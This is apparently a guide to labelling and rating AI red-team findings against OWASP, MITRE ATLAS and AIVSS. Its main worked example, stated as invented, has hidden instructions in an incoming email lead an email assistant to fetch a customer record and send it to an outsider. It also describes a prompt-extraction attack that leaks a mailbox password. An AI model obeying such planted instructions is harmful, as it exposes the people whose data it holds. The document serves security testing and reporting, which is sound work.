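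The choice between a technique and its sub-technique can also change what the buyer sees. MITRE rates LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) as Realized, meaning a threat actor has used it in a real incident, but rates its Indirect sub-technique (AML.T0051.001) only as Demonstrated. A buyer who filters a report for realized techniques would see this step under the first code and miss it under the second. The last step would pass the filter because MITRE rates AML.T0086 as Realized. AML.T0051.001 describes the event better than AML.T0051, so the mapper should use it and leave the maturity level out of the severity rating.

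A careful mapper copies each code from the technique's own entry. In release 2026.07, the entry for Web Session Cookie refers to Steal Web Session Cookie and links it to AML.T0103, but AML.T0103 is Deploy AI Agent. Anyone who copied the code from that link would attach the wrong technique to a finding, and the code would still look valid.

It is better to cite the release number than the file's date. The header of release 2026.07 still says the file was last changed on 27 May 2026, although MITRE revised the entry for AI Agent Tool Invocation on 31 July. The mapper should also check for a newer release on the day they do the mapping.

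Some of these codes are fairly new, which can puzzle a buyer who compares the report with an older one. In September 2025, MITRE added the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques, including AML.T0085.001 and AML.T0086. It worked on all 14 with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents. In the same update, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

The codes do not always lead to a remedy. MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, connects attacks to defences through entries called artifacts, but its page *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* lists none yet. For the email assistant, the enabling conditions are a more useful guide to the fix.

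### Rating severity separately

Suppose the same tester finds a second hidden message, which makes the assistant write its summaries in rhyme. In this example, also invented, the message works in 180 of 200 attempts, about thirteen times as often as the first. Both findings belong under LLM01:2026 and AML.T0051.001, but the second only briefly irritates the user, while the first gives a stranger a customer's details, which the company can't get back.

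Adding more labels narrows the gap between unlike findings without closing it. Two findings could share LLM01, LLM02 and LLM03, with the leaked record holding a business phone number in one case and bank details in the other. To rate severity, somebody has to look at the facts:

- what data or action the attack reached, and how many people it could affect;
- whether the attacker needs an account, or any help from the user;
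- whether the attacker can cheaply try again;
- whether anybody would notice, and whether the company could undo the damage.

In the example, an outsider needs only the company's email address and can try again with almost no effort. The attack could expose any customer's record, one at a time, and a leak can't be undone. The finding is "high" on the supplier's own four-level scale, where "high" means that an outsider without an account can obtain confidential customer data. The rating should come with that definition because another supplier may define "high" differently.

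### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP is developing a numerical score for AI agents called the *AI Vulnerability Scoring System* (AIVSS). It builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate flaws from 0 to 10. Lakera, a security vendor, argues for the new score in *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* and names two weaknesses of CVSS that are relevant to the email assistant. CVSS deals poorly with chained attacks, in which one weakness opens the way to the next, and different analysts can give the same flaw different scores.

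AIVSS has four inputs:

- **A CVSS v4.0 base score**, for the underlying technical flaw.
- **Ten risk amplification factors**, for features of the agent that can make a flaw worse. They include autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identities, interaction with other agents, and non-determinism, which means that the same input can produce different results.
- **A threat multiplier**, for the state of the threat.
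- **A mitigation factor**, for defences already in place.

According to the security vendor Spektion, the calculation has three steps. The CVSS base score sets the floor. The scorer then gives each of the ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. The total, called the Agentic AI Risk Score, is between 0 and 10 and reflects how much capability the agent adds. Finally, the scorer adjusts the result for the state of the threat and the mitigations.

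For the invented assistant, a scorer might give 1 each for autonomy, tool use and non-determinism. The assistant earns the autonomy point because it sends mail without approval. Memory, changing identities and other agents would get 0 if the assistant has none of them. If the remaining four factors add 1 between them, the total is 4 out of 10. If the base score is 7.0, the AIVSS score starts at that value, and the agent's features can only raise it until the scorer accounts for threat and mitigations.

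An earlier draft used a different formula. It averaged the base score and the factor total and multiplied the average by the threat multiplier:

AIVSS = ((CVSS base score + factor total) ÷ 2) × threat multiplier

With a multiplier of 1, the same inputs give (7.0 + 4.0) ÷ 2 = 5.5. CVSS rates 5.5 as medium and 7.0 as high, so the draft formula could make a flaw look milder because it was in an agent, which is the opposite of the score's purpose. An AIVSS score without a version number can mislead by a whole severity band. Anyone calculating one should follow the procedure in OWASP's current document.

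*OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (AppSec Adventures, November 2025) reported that AIVSS was a draft and that OWASP expected version 1.0 in 2026. The document on OWASP's AIVSS site is version 0.8, in which OWASP calls the work "a living framework" and invites contributions, so the formula may well change again.

Even a correct AIVSS score needs some caution. OWASP includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. In the example, a factor scored 1 is worse than one scored 0.5, but nobody has shown that it is exactly twice as bad, or that a point for memory matters as much as a point for autonomy. Adding the factors assumes both. Spektion also notes that AIVSS leaves the AI-specific calculation to the organisation using it. The score can therefore reflect that organisation's circumstances, but in a sale the supplier may be scoring its own product.

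It is less clear whether the email finding qualifies for a score. Spektion says that AIVSS depends on a published CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. A weakness that a supplier finds in private testing often won't have one. But OWASP's document scores ten general risks, such as tool misuse, rather than individual flaws with CVE entries, so a supplier can probably calculate its own base score if it shows the working.

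The ten risks in the AIVSS document overlap in subject with the Agentic Top 10, but the lists differ. For example, Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation is tenth in the AIVSS document, while Agent Goal Hijack is ASI01 in the Agentic Top 10. A mapper who uses an AIVSS risk number as an ASI code will mislabel the finding. An appendix links the two lists.

For now, a supplier does best to give its severity rating in words, with reasons, and to treat an AIVSS score as optional. If it includes a score, it should also give the AIVSS version, the base score and all ten factor scores.

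### Giving reasons and getting a second opinion

Each label needs one sentence that connects a fact in the record to the framework's definition. "LLM03:2026, because the assistant could email any address without approval" is a good reason. "LLM03:2026, because the assistant had excessive agency" only repeats the title. A mapper who can't find a fact to put after "because" should probably drop the label.

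A second person then maps the finding from the same record, without seeing the first person's labels. Lakera says CVSS scores vary with the analyst, so framework labels probably do too. OWASP's AIVSS document also notes that agentic risks such as tool misuse and goal manipulation "often overlap or reinforce each other", which makes differing labels more likely.

In the invented example, two colleagues, Ana and Ben, each map the finding. Both follow a common convention of choosing one *primary label*, under which the finding counts in the report's totals, and any number of *secondary labels*. Nobody has told them how to choose the primary label.

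| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the primary label | How the attacker got in | What the supplier can fix |
| Primary OWASP label | LLM01:2026 | LLM03:2026 |
| Secondary OWASP labels | LLM03:2026, LLM02:2026 | LLM01:2026, LLM02:2026 |
| Agentic entries | ASI01, ASI02 | ASI02, ASI01 |
| ATLAS techniques | AML.T0093, AML.T0068, AML.T0051.001, AML.T0053, AML.T0085.001, AML.T0086 | AML.T0093, AML.T0068, AML.T0051.001, AML.T0057, AML.T0086 |

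Both mappings are defensible. Ana and Ben agree on the facts and on the set of OWASP entries, but disagree about which entry comes first. Ben leaves out AML.T0053 because the code for exfiltration through a tool already covers the agent's use of one. For the customer record he chooses AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage, which covers prompts that make a model leak sensitive information, including from connected data sources. This also describes the event accurately.

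They settle the ATLAS question by checking the logs, where they find that the lookup tool fetched the record. They choose AML.T0085.001 because it describes that route specifically, while AML.T0057 would apply equally to data the model had memorised in training. They keep AML.T0053 because a security team that tracks abuse of agent tools is likely to search for it. They write both decisions down as rules for the next finding. If they had failed to agree, they could have kept both codes and marked the label as disputed rather than choosing one at random.

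The whole report has to use one rule for choosing the primary label, because the rule affects the totals. Suppose the report has twelve findings. Five are like the email finding, with LLM01 as the cause, LLM03 as the enabling condition and LLM02 as the consequence. Three have only LLM01, two have only LLM02 and two have only LLM10.

| Counting rule | LLM01 | LLM02 | LLM03 | LLM10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
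| Primary label is the cause | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Primary label is the enabling condition | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Primary label is the consequence | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Every label counts | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 22 |

*Where a finding has a single label, that label is the primary one under every rule.*

The tests and the product are the same in every row. Yet a chart based on causes shows no Excessive Agency, although five findings involved it. If the chart counts every label, a buyer may think there were 22 findings. A supplier that chose the counting rule after seeing the results could remove an awkward category from the chart without writing anything false.

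Ana and Ben use the cause of an attack as the primary label. An attack usually has one cause but may have several enabling conditions, so two people are more likely to agree on the cause. They print this rule above the totals, and next to each primary total they give the total number of findings with that label. The line for LLM03 then reads "0 primary, 5 in all", which shows a buyer that LLM03 is worth asking about. For findings without an attacker, such as most cases of Misinformation, they use the consequence instead.

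ATLAS codes describe the sequence of steps in an attack, so a finding doesn't need a primary ATLAS code. Totals of these codes count attack steps, so a high total may come from a few long attacks. The email finding alone adds six codes under Ana's mapping and five under Ben's.

### The completed record

The completed record holds the facts, the labels with their reasons, the severity rating and the rejected alternatives. All the details are invented except the framework codes, titles and versions.

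| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Hidden instructions in an email make the assistant send a customer record to an outsider |
| System under test | Email assistant, build 4.2, on a hosted model fixed to one dated version; made-up customer data |
| Tools and permissions | Reads the mailbox, opens any customer record, emails any address without approval |
| Attack path | Outsider's message arrives; assistant follows its hidden instructions, looks up a customer record and emails it out |
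| Attempts and results | 200 attempts: 155 with no effect, 31 with a lookup only, 14 with the record sent outside |
| Definition of success | The customer record reaches the outside test address |
| Cause (primary label) | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection, because text in an incoming message changed what the assistant did |
| Enabling condition (secondary label) | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency, because the assistant could open every record and send mail without approval |
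| Consequence (secondary label) | LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure, because a confidential record reached an outsider |
| Agentic entries | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack, because the attacker's aim replaced the user's; ASI02 Tool Misuse, because the assistant used legitimate tools to leak data |
| ATLAS: delivery | AML.T0093, because the prompt arrived by email; AML.T0068, because the instructions were hidden |
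| ATLAS: injection | AML.T0051.001, because the assistant took the instructions from content it was reading |
| ATLAS: use of tools | AML.T0053, because the attacker acted through the agent's tools; AML.T0085.001, because a lookup tool fetched the record |
| ATLAS: exfiltration | AML.T0086, because the assistant's own email tool carried the record out |
| Labels considered and rejected | LLM10:2026, because no program ran the output as a command or query; ASI03, because the user could open the same record; AML.T0057, because AML.T0085.001 names the route |
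| Severity | High: an outsider without an account can obtain confidential customer data |
| AIVSS | No score given |
| Framework versions | OWASP LLM Top 10 2026; OWASP Agentic Top 10, December 2025; ATLAS 2026.07 |
| Mapped by | Ana and Ben, independently; they differed on the primary label and two ATLAS techniques, and settled both |
| Fix and retest | Open: limit lookups to the sender's own record, require approval for outside addresses, then repeat all 200 attempts |

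## How testing tools and published crosswalks assign labels

Ana and Ben mapped one finding by hand and had time to check the logs when they disagreed. An automated tool may run thousands of *probes* (prepared attacks or test cases), and few suppliers will map that many results by hand. Instead, software either labels each probe in advance, based on what the probe is meant to test, or chooses a label afterwards, based on what the system did.

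Labels set in advance take little work to assign, and the same probe gets the same label in every run, so a supplier can easily compare this month's results with last month's. But the label describes what the tester intended, and an attack can succeed in a way the tester did not expect.

Dreadnode's *Compliance*, a documentation page for a red-teaming platform, gives an example of an attack meant to make a system reveal its own instructions. In the attack, called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a model writes many versions of a prompt and develops the promising ones. Dreadnode automatically tags the findings with OWASP's LLM07:2025 (System Prompt Leakage) and ATLAS's AML.T0051.000 (direct prompt injection).

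Suppose a tester runs this attack on the email assistant (the rest of the case is invented). One version of the prompt asks for "the instructions you were given". The assistant does not reveal its own instructions, but it searches the company's mailbox for the word "instructions". It finds a message telling the finance manager how to log in to the bank and quotes it, including the password, to a user who should not have access to it. An automatic grader that looks for confidential text counts the attempt as a success.

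The tag LLM07:2025 is now wrong, because no system prompt leaked. The finding belongs under LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure. The ATLAS tag is also doubtful. The assistant's own search tool exposed the password, and AML.T0085.001, which covers data fetched through an agent's tools, describes that better. An engineer who trusted the tags would work on hiding the assistant's instructions and leave the mailbox search unchanged.

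Dreadnode says its tags also depend on the goal and on "finding characteristics", so the platform may correct some cases like this one. It also says each attack has a predefined set of mappings, which the platform applies to every finding from that attack. Someone should therefore read the transcript of an important finding before the label goes to a customer.

### How the tools assign their labels

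Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, sets the vulnerability category before it runs a test. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, a *plugin* writes hostile inputs for one type of vulnerability, and a *strategy* determines how to deliver them, for example in an encoded form or over several turns of conversation. The resulting probe includes metadata about the vulnerability it is meant to test. After the system replies, another model grades whether the attack succeeded, and Promptfoo produces a finding with a vulnerability type, a severity, the attack vector and steps to fix the problem.

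Promptfoo appears to assign the OWASP entry based on the plugin. The shorthand owasp:llm:02 selects a ready-made group of plugins for Sensitive Information Disclosure, most of which try to extract personal data in different ways. Promptfoo then produces a report card arranged by OWASP entry. Its guide uses the 2025 edition of the OWASP list, but the shorthand doesn't include a year.

Promptfoo assigns some plugins to several OWASP entries. It uses its hallucination plugin for both Misinformation and Data and Model Poisoning. Its overreliance plugin, which checks whether a model accepts a user's false assumptions, covers those two and Excessive Agency, so a single weakness could appear under three entries. A buyer who sees a failure under poisoning should ask which plugin produced it, because a model can hallucinate even if nobody has tampered with its training data.

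For ATLAS, Promptfoo groups its plugins by tactic. It lists 16 tactics and marks one, AI Model Access, as a gap because it has no direct checks for it. The plugin for indirect prompt injection appears under Initial Access, AI Attack Staging and Exfiltration, so the hidden message that made the email assistant write in rhyme could count as a failure under Exfiltration even though no data leaked.

Other placements are hard to defend. Promptfoo describes Resource Development as attackers obtaining what they need to support an attack, yet it files a plugin there that checks whether a chatbot refuses questions about illegal drugs. Answering such a question is a safety problem, but the answer doesn't help anyone attack an AI system.

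Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins in six categories. By default, the report covers every framework that Promptfoo supports, including the EU AI Act, ISO 42001 and the GDPR, unless the user filters the list. A report with all of these headings therefore doesn't show a buyer that anyone considered each framework, because the supplier may have left the default setting unchanged.

Labels can lose more detail when results move from one tool to another. DefectDojo's *Promptfoo (LLM eval & red-teaming)* explains how DefectDojo, a system for tracking security findings, imports Promptfoo's results. DefectDojo merges all failures of one plugin against one target into a single finding, keeps the highest severity and records how many attempts failed the test. It then assigns a code from CWE, a public catalogue of types of software weakness, based on the plugin or harm category. If one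 plugin succeeds 14 times by three different routes, the results become one finding with one weakness code. DefectDojo calls this a "starter mapping".

garak, another open-source scanner, stores labels in the code of the probe. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how this works with its own categories. The programmer who writes a probe gives it a list of tags, and the tags may come from any taxonomy written in a standard format. A probe for bullying, for instance, has one tag from a set of risk cards and another for AVID's category of toxicity. Detectors, the parts of garak that examine the replies, can have tags as well.

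A garak report may contain no OWASP entries. The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* leave the report's taxonomy empty. Garak's summary does include a table of attack techniques by attacker intent, based on a separate family of tags. The table's totals count each detector's check of an attempt as one evaluation, so 100 attempts checked by two detectors appear as 200. If garak can't score any of the outputs for an intent, the table shows 0/0, which a reader could mistake for a clean result.

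Gautam's *Advancing AI Red Teaming* describes how HackerOne, which runs security tests for other companies, starts with the finding and classifies it against the OWASP LLM Top 10 of 2025 and the Agentic Top 10 (which HackerOne dates 2026, although OWASP published it in December 2025). Software then cross-references each accepted finding to other frameworks, with separate views for the NIST framework and ATLAS. Gautam doesn't specify whether a person or a program chooses the OWASP entry.

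Gautam says the automatic step replaces spreadsheets, which he considers slow and prone to error. It should prevent typing mistakes, but if the first label is wrong, the software will copy the error into every other framework, and the matching labels will look like independent confirmation. HackerOne also states that the result is not a regulatory certification and doesn't guarantee compliance.

| Tool | Basis of the label | OWASP editions | What the report shows |
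|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | The plugin that wrote the probe | LLM 2025; also supports the agentic list | A report card by OWASP entry, and other frameworks unless filtered |
| garak | Tags in the probe's code | Depends on the tags | Results by technique and intent; a taxonomy is optional |
| Dreadnode | Mappings attached to the attack, plus the goal and features of the finding | LLM 2025 and Agentic | A progress bar for each framework, with the matched categories |
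| HackerOne | Classification of the finding, then an automatic crosswalk | LLM 2025 and Agentic | The finding's categories, with views for NIST and ATLAS |

A tool's list of categories can also contain mistakes. Dreadnode lists ASI04 as Insecure Data Handling, but OWASP's title for it is Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. Dreadnode also lists ASI05 as Insecure Output Handling, which OWASP calls Unexpected Code Execution. Its ATLAS list has AML.T0048 as Data Exfiltration, whereas Cisco's published table uses that code for External Harms. A buyer who received a data-handling finding labeled ASI04 could look up the code in OWASP's list and read about supply chain vulnerabilities instead.

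### A supplier's own categories mapped outward

Some companies sort findings into their own categories and link those categories to the public frameworks. This suits suppliers whose tests cover subjects the frameworks leave out, and it lets them keep their records stable when OWASP renumbers a list. Cisco's *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy* has 37 subcategories, with one column for the 2025 OWASP list and another for ATLAS.

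Cisco marks some cells "N/A" instead of forcing a label, which is more useful to a buyer. It gives no ATLAS technique for cross-site scripting, in which a model's output contains code that runs in a user's browser. Its entry for general model vulnerabilities has no match in either framework.

Other mappings look more forced. Cisco files 16 of the 37 subcategories under LLM01:2025, Prompt Injection, but only two are kinds of prompt injection. The rest include hate speech, profanity, self-harm, environmental harm and financial harm. OWASP's broad definition of LLM01 partly justifies this, but the LLM01 total in a report based on this table could consist mostly of rude or dangerous answers to direct questions. Cisco also files disinformation under LLM01 but hallucinations under Misinformation.

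A buyer can tell apart findings that share an OWASP code if the supplier prints its own category next to the code, as in "Profanity, LLM01:2025". The code alone would suggest that an attacker had taken control of the model.

### OWASP's crosswalk

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (1 September 2026) is a table that links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act and standards from NIST and ISO. OWASP suggests using it to find controls for a particular risk, look for gaps and turn OWASP's guidance into a security programme.

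The project has grown quickly, so a report that cites "the OWASP crosswalk" needs to give its date, as it would for the lists themselves. Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* described a version from April 2026 with 41 vulnerabilities from three lists: the LLM Top 10 of 2025, the Agentic Top 10, and a list of 21 data security risks. That version covered 20 frameworks in 67 files.

Guilherme Junior, who created the crosswalk and leads OWASP's work on data security for generative AI, described every file as an answer to one question: "which controls from framework X address vulnerability Y?" A company needs that answer to decide how to protect a product, but it doesn't determine which labels a finding should get. A mapper can use a crosswalk to look up which techniques often accompany Sensitive Information Disclosure, but needs the log to identify which one happened.

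The April version could also produce a gap report without any test. A user selected the frameworks the company had implemented, and a web page displayed the gaps, a process the project advertised as taking 60 seconds. Uploading results from a testing tool was a separate step. A report from a company that ran attacks against its product may therefore look the same as one from a company that only selected frameworks.

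For companies that did test, the project supplied 25 ready-made test profiles, each mapped to OWASP entries. Thirteen were for garak and six for PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for attacking AI systems. When a company runs one of the PyRIT profiles, the result carries a label that the crosswalk's contributors chose before the test, so it has the same weakness as the tag on Dreadnode's attack.

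The quality of the crosswalk depends on who checked each mapping. The April version included a program that validated contributions by examining their sections, web links and counts. Such a program can reject an incomplete file but can't detect a plausible mapping between two unrelated entries. OWASP's September page gives the number of vulnerabilities and frameworks, but not how many mappings a named expert has reviewed. Until a mapper knows that, it is sensible to treat each mapping as a suggestion and compare the two definitions before using it.

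### What a link between two entries means

A tick in a table shows that two entries are related, but not how closely. The April crosswalk had a matrix of 20 frameworks against three lists, and all 60 cells were ticked. This was reasonable because the matrix showed which mapping files existed, but a reader could mistake the ticks for 60 close matches.

NIST IR 8477, a US standards agency report on mapping one framework to another, offers a more exact vocabulary. It treats each entry as a set and defines five relationships between sets. In the examples here, each number stands for one finding that fits the entry.

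| Relationship of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both cover the same things | A = {1, 2}, B = {1, 2} |
| Subset | B covers everything in A and more | A = {1}, B = {1, 2} |
| Superset | A covers everything in B and more | A = {1, 2}, B = {1} |
| Intersects | They share something, and each also covers something else | A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} |
| None | They share nothing | A = {1}, B = {2} |

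Indirect prompt injection in ATLAS is a subset of prompt injection. OWASP's Sensitive Information Disclosure only partly overlaps with exfiltration through an agent's tools, because some disclosures are sent by email while others appear on the screen. An attacker can also use a tool to take material that belongs under another OWASP entry.

Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) applies this method to OWASP's older list for web applications. Each row gives the relationship, a rationale and a strength. Broken Access Control "intersects with" a control on changes in employees' roles, with a strength of 8, and a control on having a security programme for embedded technology, with a strength of 3. The relationship is the same in both rows, so the strength column is needed to distinguish them. Keeping old permissions after changing jobs is a typical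 access problem, while the connection to embedded technology is remote.

Some crosswalks work in only one direction. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, maps its controls for generative AI to a set of detection rules, and calls the mapping "one-way and lossy". The rules detect things close to a control's purpose but are not equivalent to the control, so a supplier could not claim to meet a control just because it runs the matching rule. By contrast, OWASP describes its crosswalk between the Agentic Top 10 and AIUC-1, the certification standard for AI agents, as bidirectional.

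### Why chained links can be false

Suppliers often need a link that no table provides, and it is tempting to join two tables. If one connects A to B and another connects B to C, it seems to follow that A is connected to C. Four findings are enough to prove that it doesn't:

- A = {1, 2}
- B = {2, 3}
- C = {3, 4}

A and B share finding 2, and B and C share finding 3, but A and C share no findings. If C were {2, 4} instead, B would still overlap both A and C, but A and C would share finding 2. So we can't infer from B's overlaps with A and C whether A and C overlap each other.

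Cisco's table places both cross-site scripting and database injection under LLM05:2025, Improper Output Handling. It also maps database injection to the ATLAS technique AML.T0053, now called AI Agent Tool Invocation. Cisco considered the same technique for cross-site scripting and left that cell empty. Someone who inferred the ATLAS technique from the OWASP label alone would attach AML.T0053 to both.

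Some chains are safe. The next table assumes that every entry covers at least one possible finding, and uses "overlaps" for NIST's "intersects".

| A and B | B and C | What follows about A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | Any relationship | A relates to C exactly as B does |
| A is inside B | B is inside C | A is inside C |
| A contains B | B overlaps C | They share something |
| A overlaps B | B is inside C | They share something |
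| A is inside B | B overlaps C | Nothing |
| A is inside B | B contains C | Nothing |
| A overlaps B | B overlaps C | Nothing |

The fifth row covers software that derives an ATLAS code from a finding's OWASP entry alone. The finding falls within the entry, but the entry only overlaps with several ATLAS techniques. A finding under LLM02:2026 might involve an email tool, a search tool or data the model memorised in training, and the entry doesn't specify which. HackerOne's software has the same problem if it chooses ATLAS techniques from the OWASP classification alone, although it may well use more of the finding.

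The remedy is to map the finding to each framework separately, using the test record. A crosswalk still saves time because it narrows more than a hundred techniques to a short list of candidates.

### Measuring whether labellers agree

Suppliers can increasingly ask a language model to read the record and choose the labels. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* warns that models can invent categories that look valid to a human reviewer. For example, a model might return LLM11:2026, although the list stops at ten. A short program that compares every code and title with the official list costs almost nothing to run and will catch this error, but it won't catch a real code assigned to the wrong finding.

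The alliance recommends comparing the model's labels with labels from another method, such as a published crosswalk, so that a person can check the ones that differ. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have learned from the same crosswalk, and the crosswalk's label may come from a false chain of mappings.

Dreadnode and HackerOne describe automatic mapping without saying how often a human expert would choose the same labels. A supplier can measure this on its own findings. Suppose Ana and a program each label the same 50 findings, choosing either LLM01 or LLM02 as the primary label for each one. If they agree on 40, their agreement rate is 80%.

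But each of them chose LLM01 for 35 findings and LLM02 for 15. If both had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on LLM01 in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and on LLM02 in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so 58% in all. A common statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

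A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the two labellers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Correcting for chance is especially important for OWASP labels because LLM01 is so broad. A program that put every finding under LLM01 would match Ana's labels 70% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

ATLAS needs a different measure because a finding usually has several techniques. One option is to divide the number of codes both labellers chose by the number that either chose. For the email finding, Ana listed six techniques and Ben listed five. They had four in common out of seven in all, so the score was 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. Both had described the attack accurately. A low score can mean that ATLAS has two reasonable codes for the same step, so the labellers should read the disagreements before deciding that either made a mistake.

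## How the frameworks change and how to keep a mapping correct

Two careful labellers can also disagree because they are using different editions of the OWASP list. In the 2025 edition, LLM06 is Excessive Agency, so a labeller might use it for a finding that the email assistant can email strangers. A reader with the 2026 edition will take the code to mean Unbounded Consumption and may look for runaway costs instead. In the 2023 edition, according to Respan, LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure.

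Eight of the ten entries changed number in 2026. The third column draws on the accounts of Respan and Invicti.

| 2025 | 2026 | Scope in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | Adds instructions hidden in images, audio or video |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Covers logs, tool calls and even response times, as well as the answer itself |
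| LLM03 Supply Chain | LLM04 Supply Chain | Adds model files that turn out to differ from their description |
| LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Adds fine-tuning that strips out a model's safety behaviour |
| LLM05 Improper Output Handling | LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Adds terminal control codes, links that load by themselves, and insecure code written by assistants |
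| LLM06 Excessive Agency | LLM03 Excessive Agency | Adds a cross-reference to the Agentic Top 10 |
| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Widened from the system prompt to everything the user isn't meant to see |
| LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Unchanged |
| LLM09 Misinformation | LLM07 Misinformation | More about wrong output that sets off an action |
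| LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | More about requests that are cheap to send and expensive to answer |

Using find-and-replace to apply the table can introduce errors. Someone working through the 2025 numbers in order changes LLM03 to LLM04, then changes every LLM04 to LLM05, including the ones just created. By the end, Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning and Improper Output Handling have all become LLM06, while System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses have become LLM07. Five of the ten categories have the wrong code, but checking only that each code is valid won't reveal the errors, because all the codes exist. Including the year in each code prevents this, because replacing LLM04:2025 does not change LLM04:2026.

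### When the scope changes along with the name

System Prompt Leakage covered leaks of the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. SecureFlag, which trains developers in security, says Hidden Context Exposure also covers retrieved policy text, descriptions of the tools the model can call, and any other rules the application adds out of the user's view.

Suppose a user gets the email assistant to list its tools and their settings, but none of its instructions. Under the 2025 list, a mapper could reasonably have left this finding unlabeled, because no system prompt leaked. In the 2026 edition, it belongs under LLM08 if the leak materially helps an attacker, and this one does because it reveals that the mail tool accepts any address.

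Invicti reports that OWASP's severity scale for this entry runs from informational to critical, where critical means the leak lets an attacker go on to run code or take large amounts of data. A password in the hidden text also belongs under LLM02.

Most findings correctly filed under LLM07:2025 can move to LLM08:2026, but a finding under LLM08:2026 may not have fit LLM07:2025. If a supplier reports two of these findings one year and six the next, the increase may be due to the product leaking more or to the wider category.

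Some entries have no single successor. OWASP dropped Insecure Plugin Design after the 2023 edition, and according to Respan its subject is now split between Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool is allowed to do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from. The old label doesn't show which applies to a finding, so someone has to check the test record.

The 2026 wording also settles whether LLM02 fits the email finding, which was in doubt because the assistant never displayed the record to the attacker. Respan says the 2026 entry counts tool-call arguments as a place where disclosure can happen, and the assistant passed the record to its mail tool as an argument.

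### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

OWASP based earlier rankings on practitioners' judgement alone. ReversingLabs reports that for the 2026 edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which (86%) had enough detail.

The community vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data could not overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter enough for the data to move an entry when it differed widely from the vote.

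Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but incident counts alone would have put it outside the top ten, so its final rank depends on how OWASP combined the two. A weighted average of ranks would give prompt injection at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and an entry that came second on both would beat it with 2. OWASP presumably combined scores instead. In that case, prompt injection could stay ahead of a rival only if its lead in the vote was more than a third of its deficit on incidents.

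Invicti reports that OWASP's authors explain the low count by a "defense effect". Security teams fight prompt injection so hard, the argument goes, that few clean exploits reach a public database, and the count understates the risk. This is plausible, but a low count could have other causes:

- Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in software that many organisations install. An attack on one company's own assistant may never get an entry.
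- A classifier that gives each incident one category may file it under the consequence. The email attack would then count as Sensitive Information Disclosure.
- The victim may not notice. An assistant that forwards an invoice leaves behind what looks like ordinary mail.
- Attackers may seldom use prompt injection because easier methods work.

The first three would also mean that the count understates the risk, but for reasons unrelated to good defences. The fourth would mean that practitioners overestimate the risk.

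Sensitive Information Disclosure offers a rough test of OWASP's explanation. Companies have worked hard to prevent data leaks for decades, so if strong defences reduce the number of recorded incidents, they should do so here too. Yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that the vote and the incidents correspond closely for this entry. This counts a little against the explanation, although data leaks may also be harder to keep quiet. A proper test would compare successful attacks with attempted ones in well-defended and poorly defended systems, but public incident records rarely include failed attacks.

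Invicti goes further than OWASP in claiming that low incident counts mean the defences are working, but the counts alone can't show that. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If defences are keeping the counts low, it is probably by limiting what the model can reach.

Misinformation has the opposite pattern, and the widest gap on the list. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the data reflects what has caused harm. Practitioners may also have ranked it low because they think first of attackers, and a model can give false information without an attacker being involved.

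### What a rank can tell a buyer

A buyer with two weeks and no AI specialists can use the ranking to decide what to ask about first. It is a reasonable guide to where problems tend to arise across many applications, but it doesn't give the probability of a problem in any one of them. A product that never searches documents by similarity has little exposure to LLM09. For a tool that summarises medical notes and files them automatically, Misinformation could easily be the worst risk on the list, despite ranking seventh.

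A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. Improper Output Handling dropped five places, the furthest of any entry, while OWASP widened the entry's scope. Patel calls this "a relative move on a crowded list". The new rank is not a good reason for a supplier to stop testing for it.

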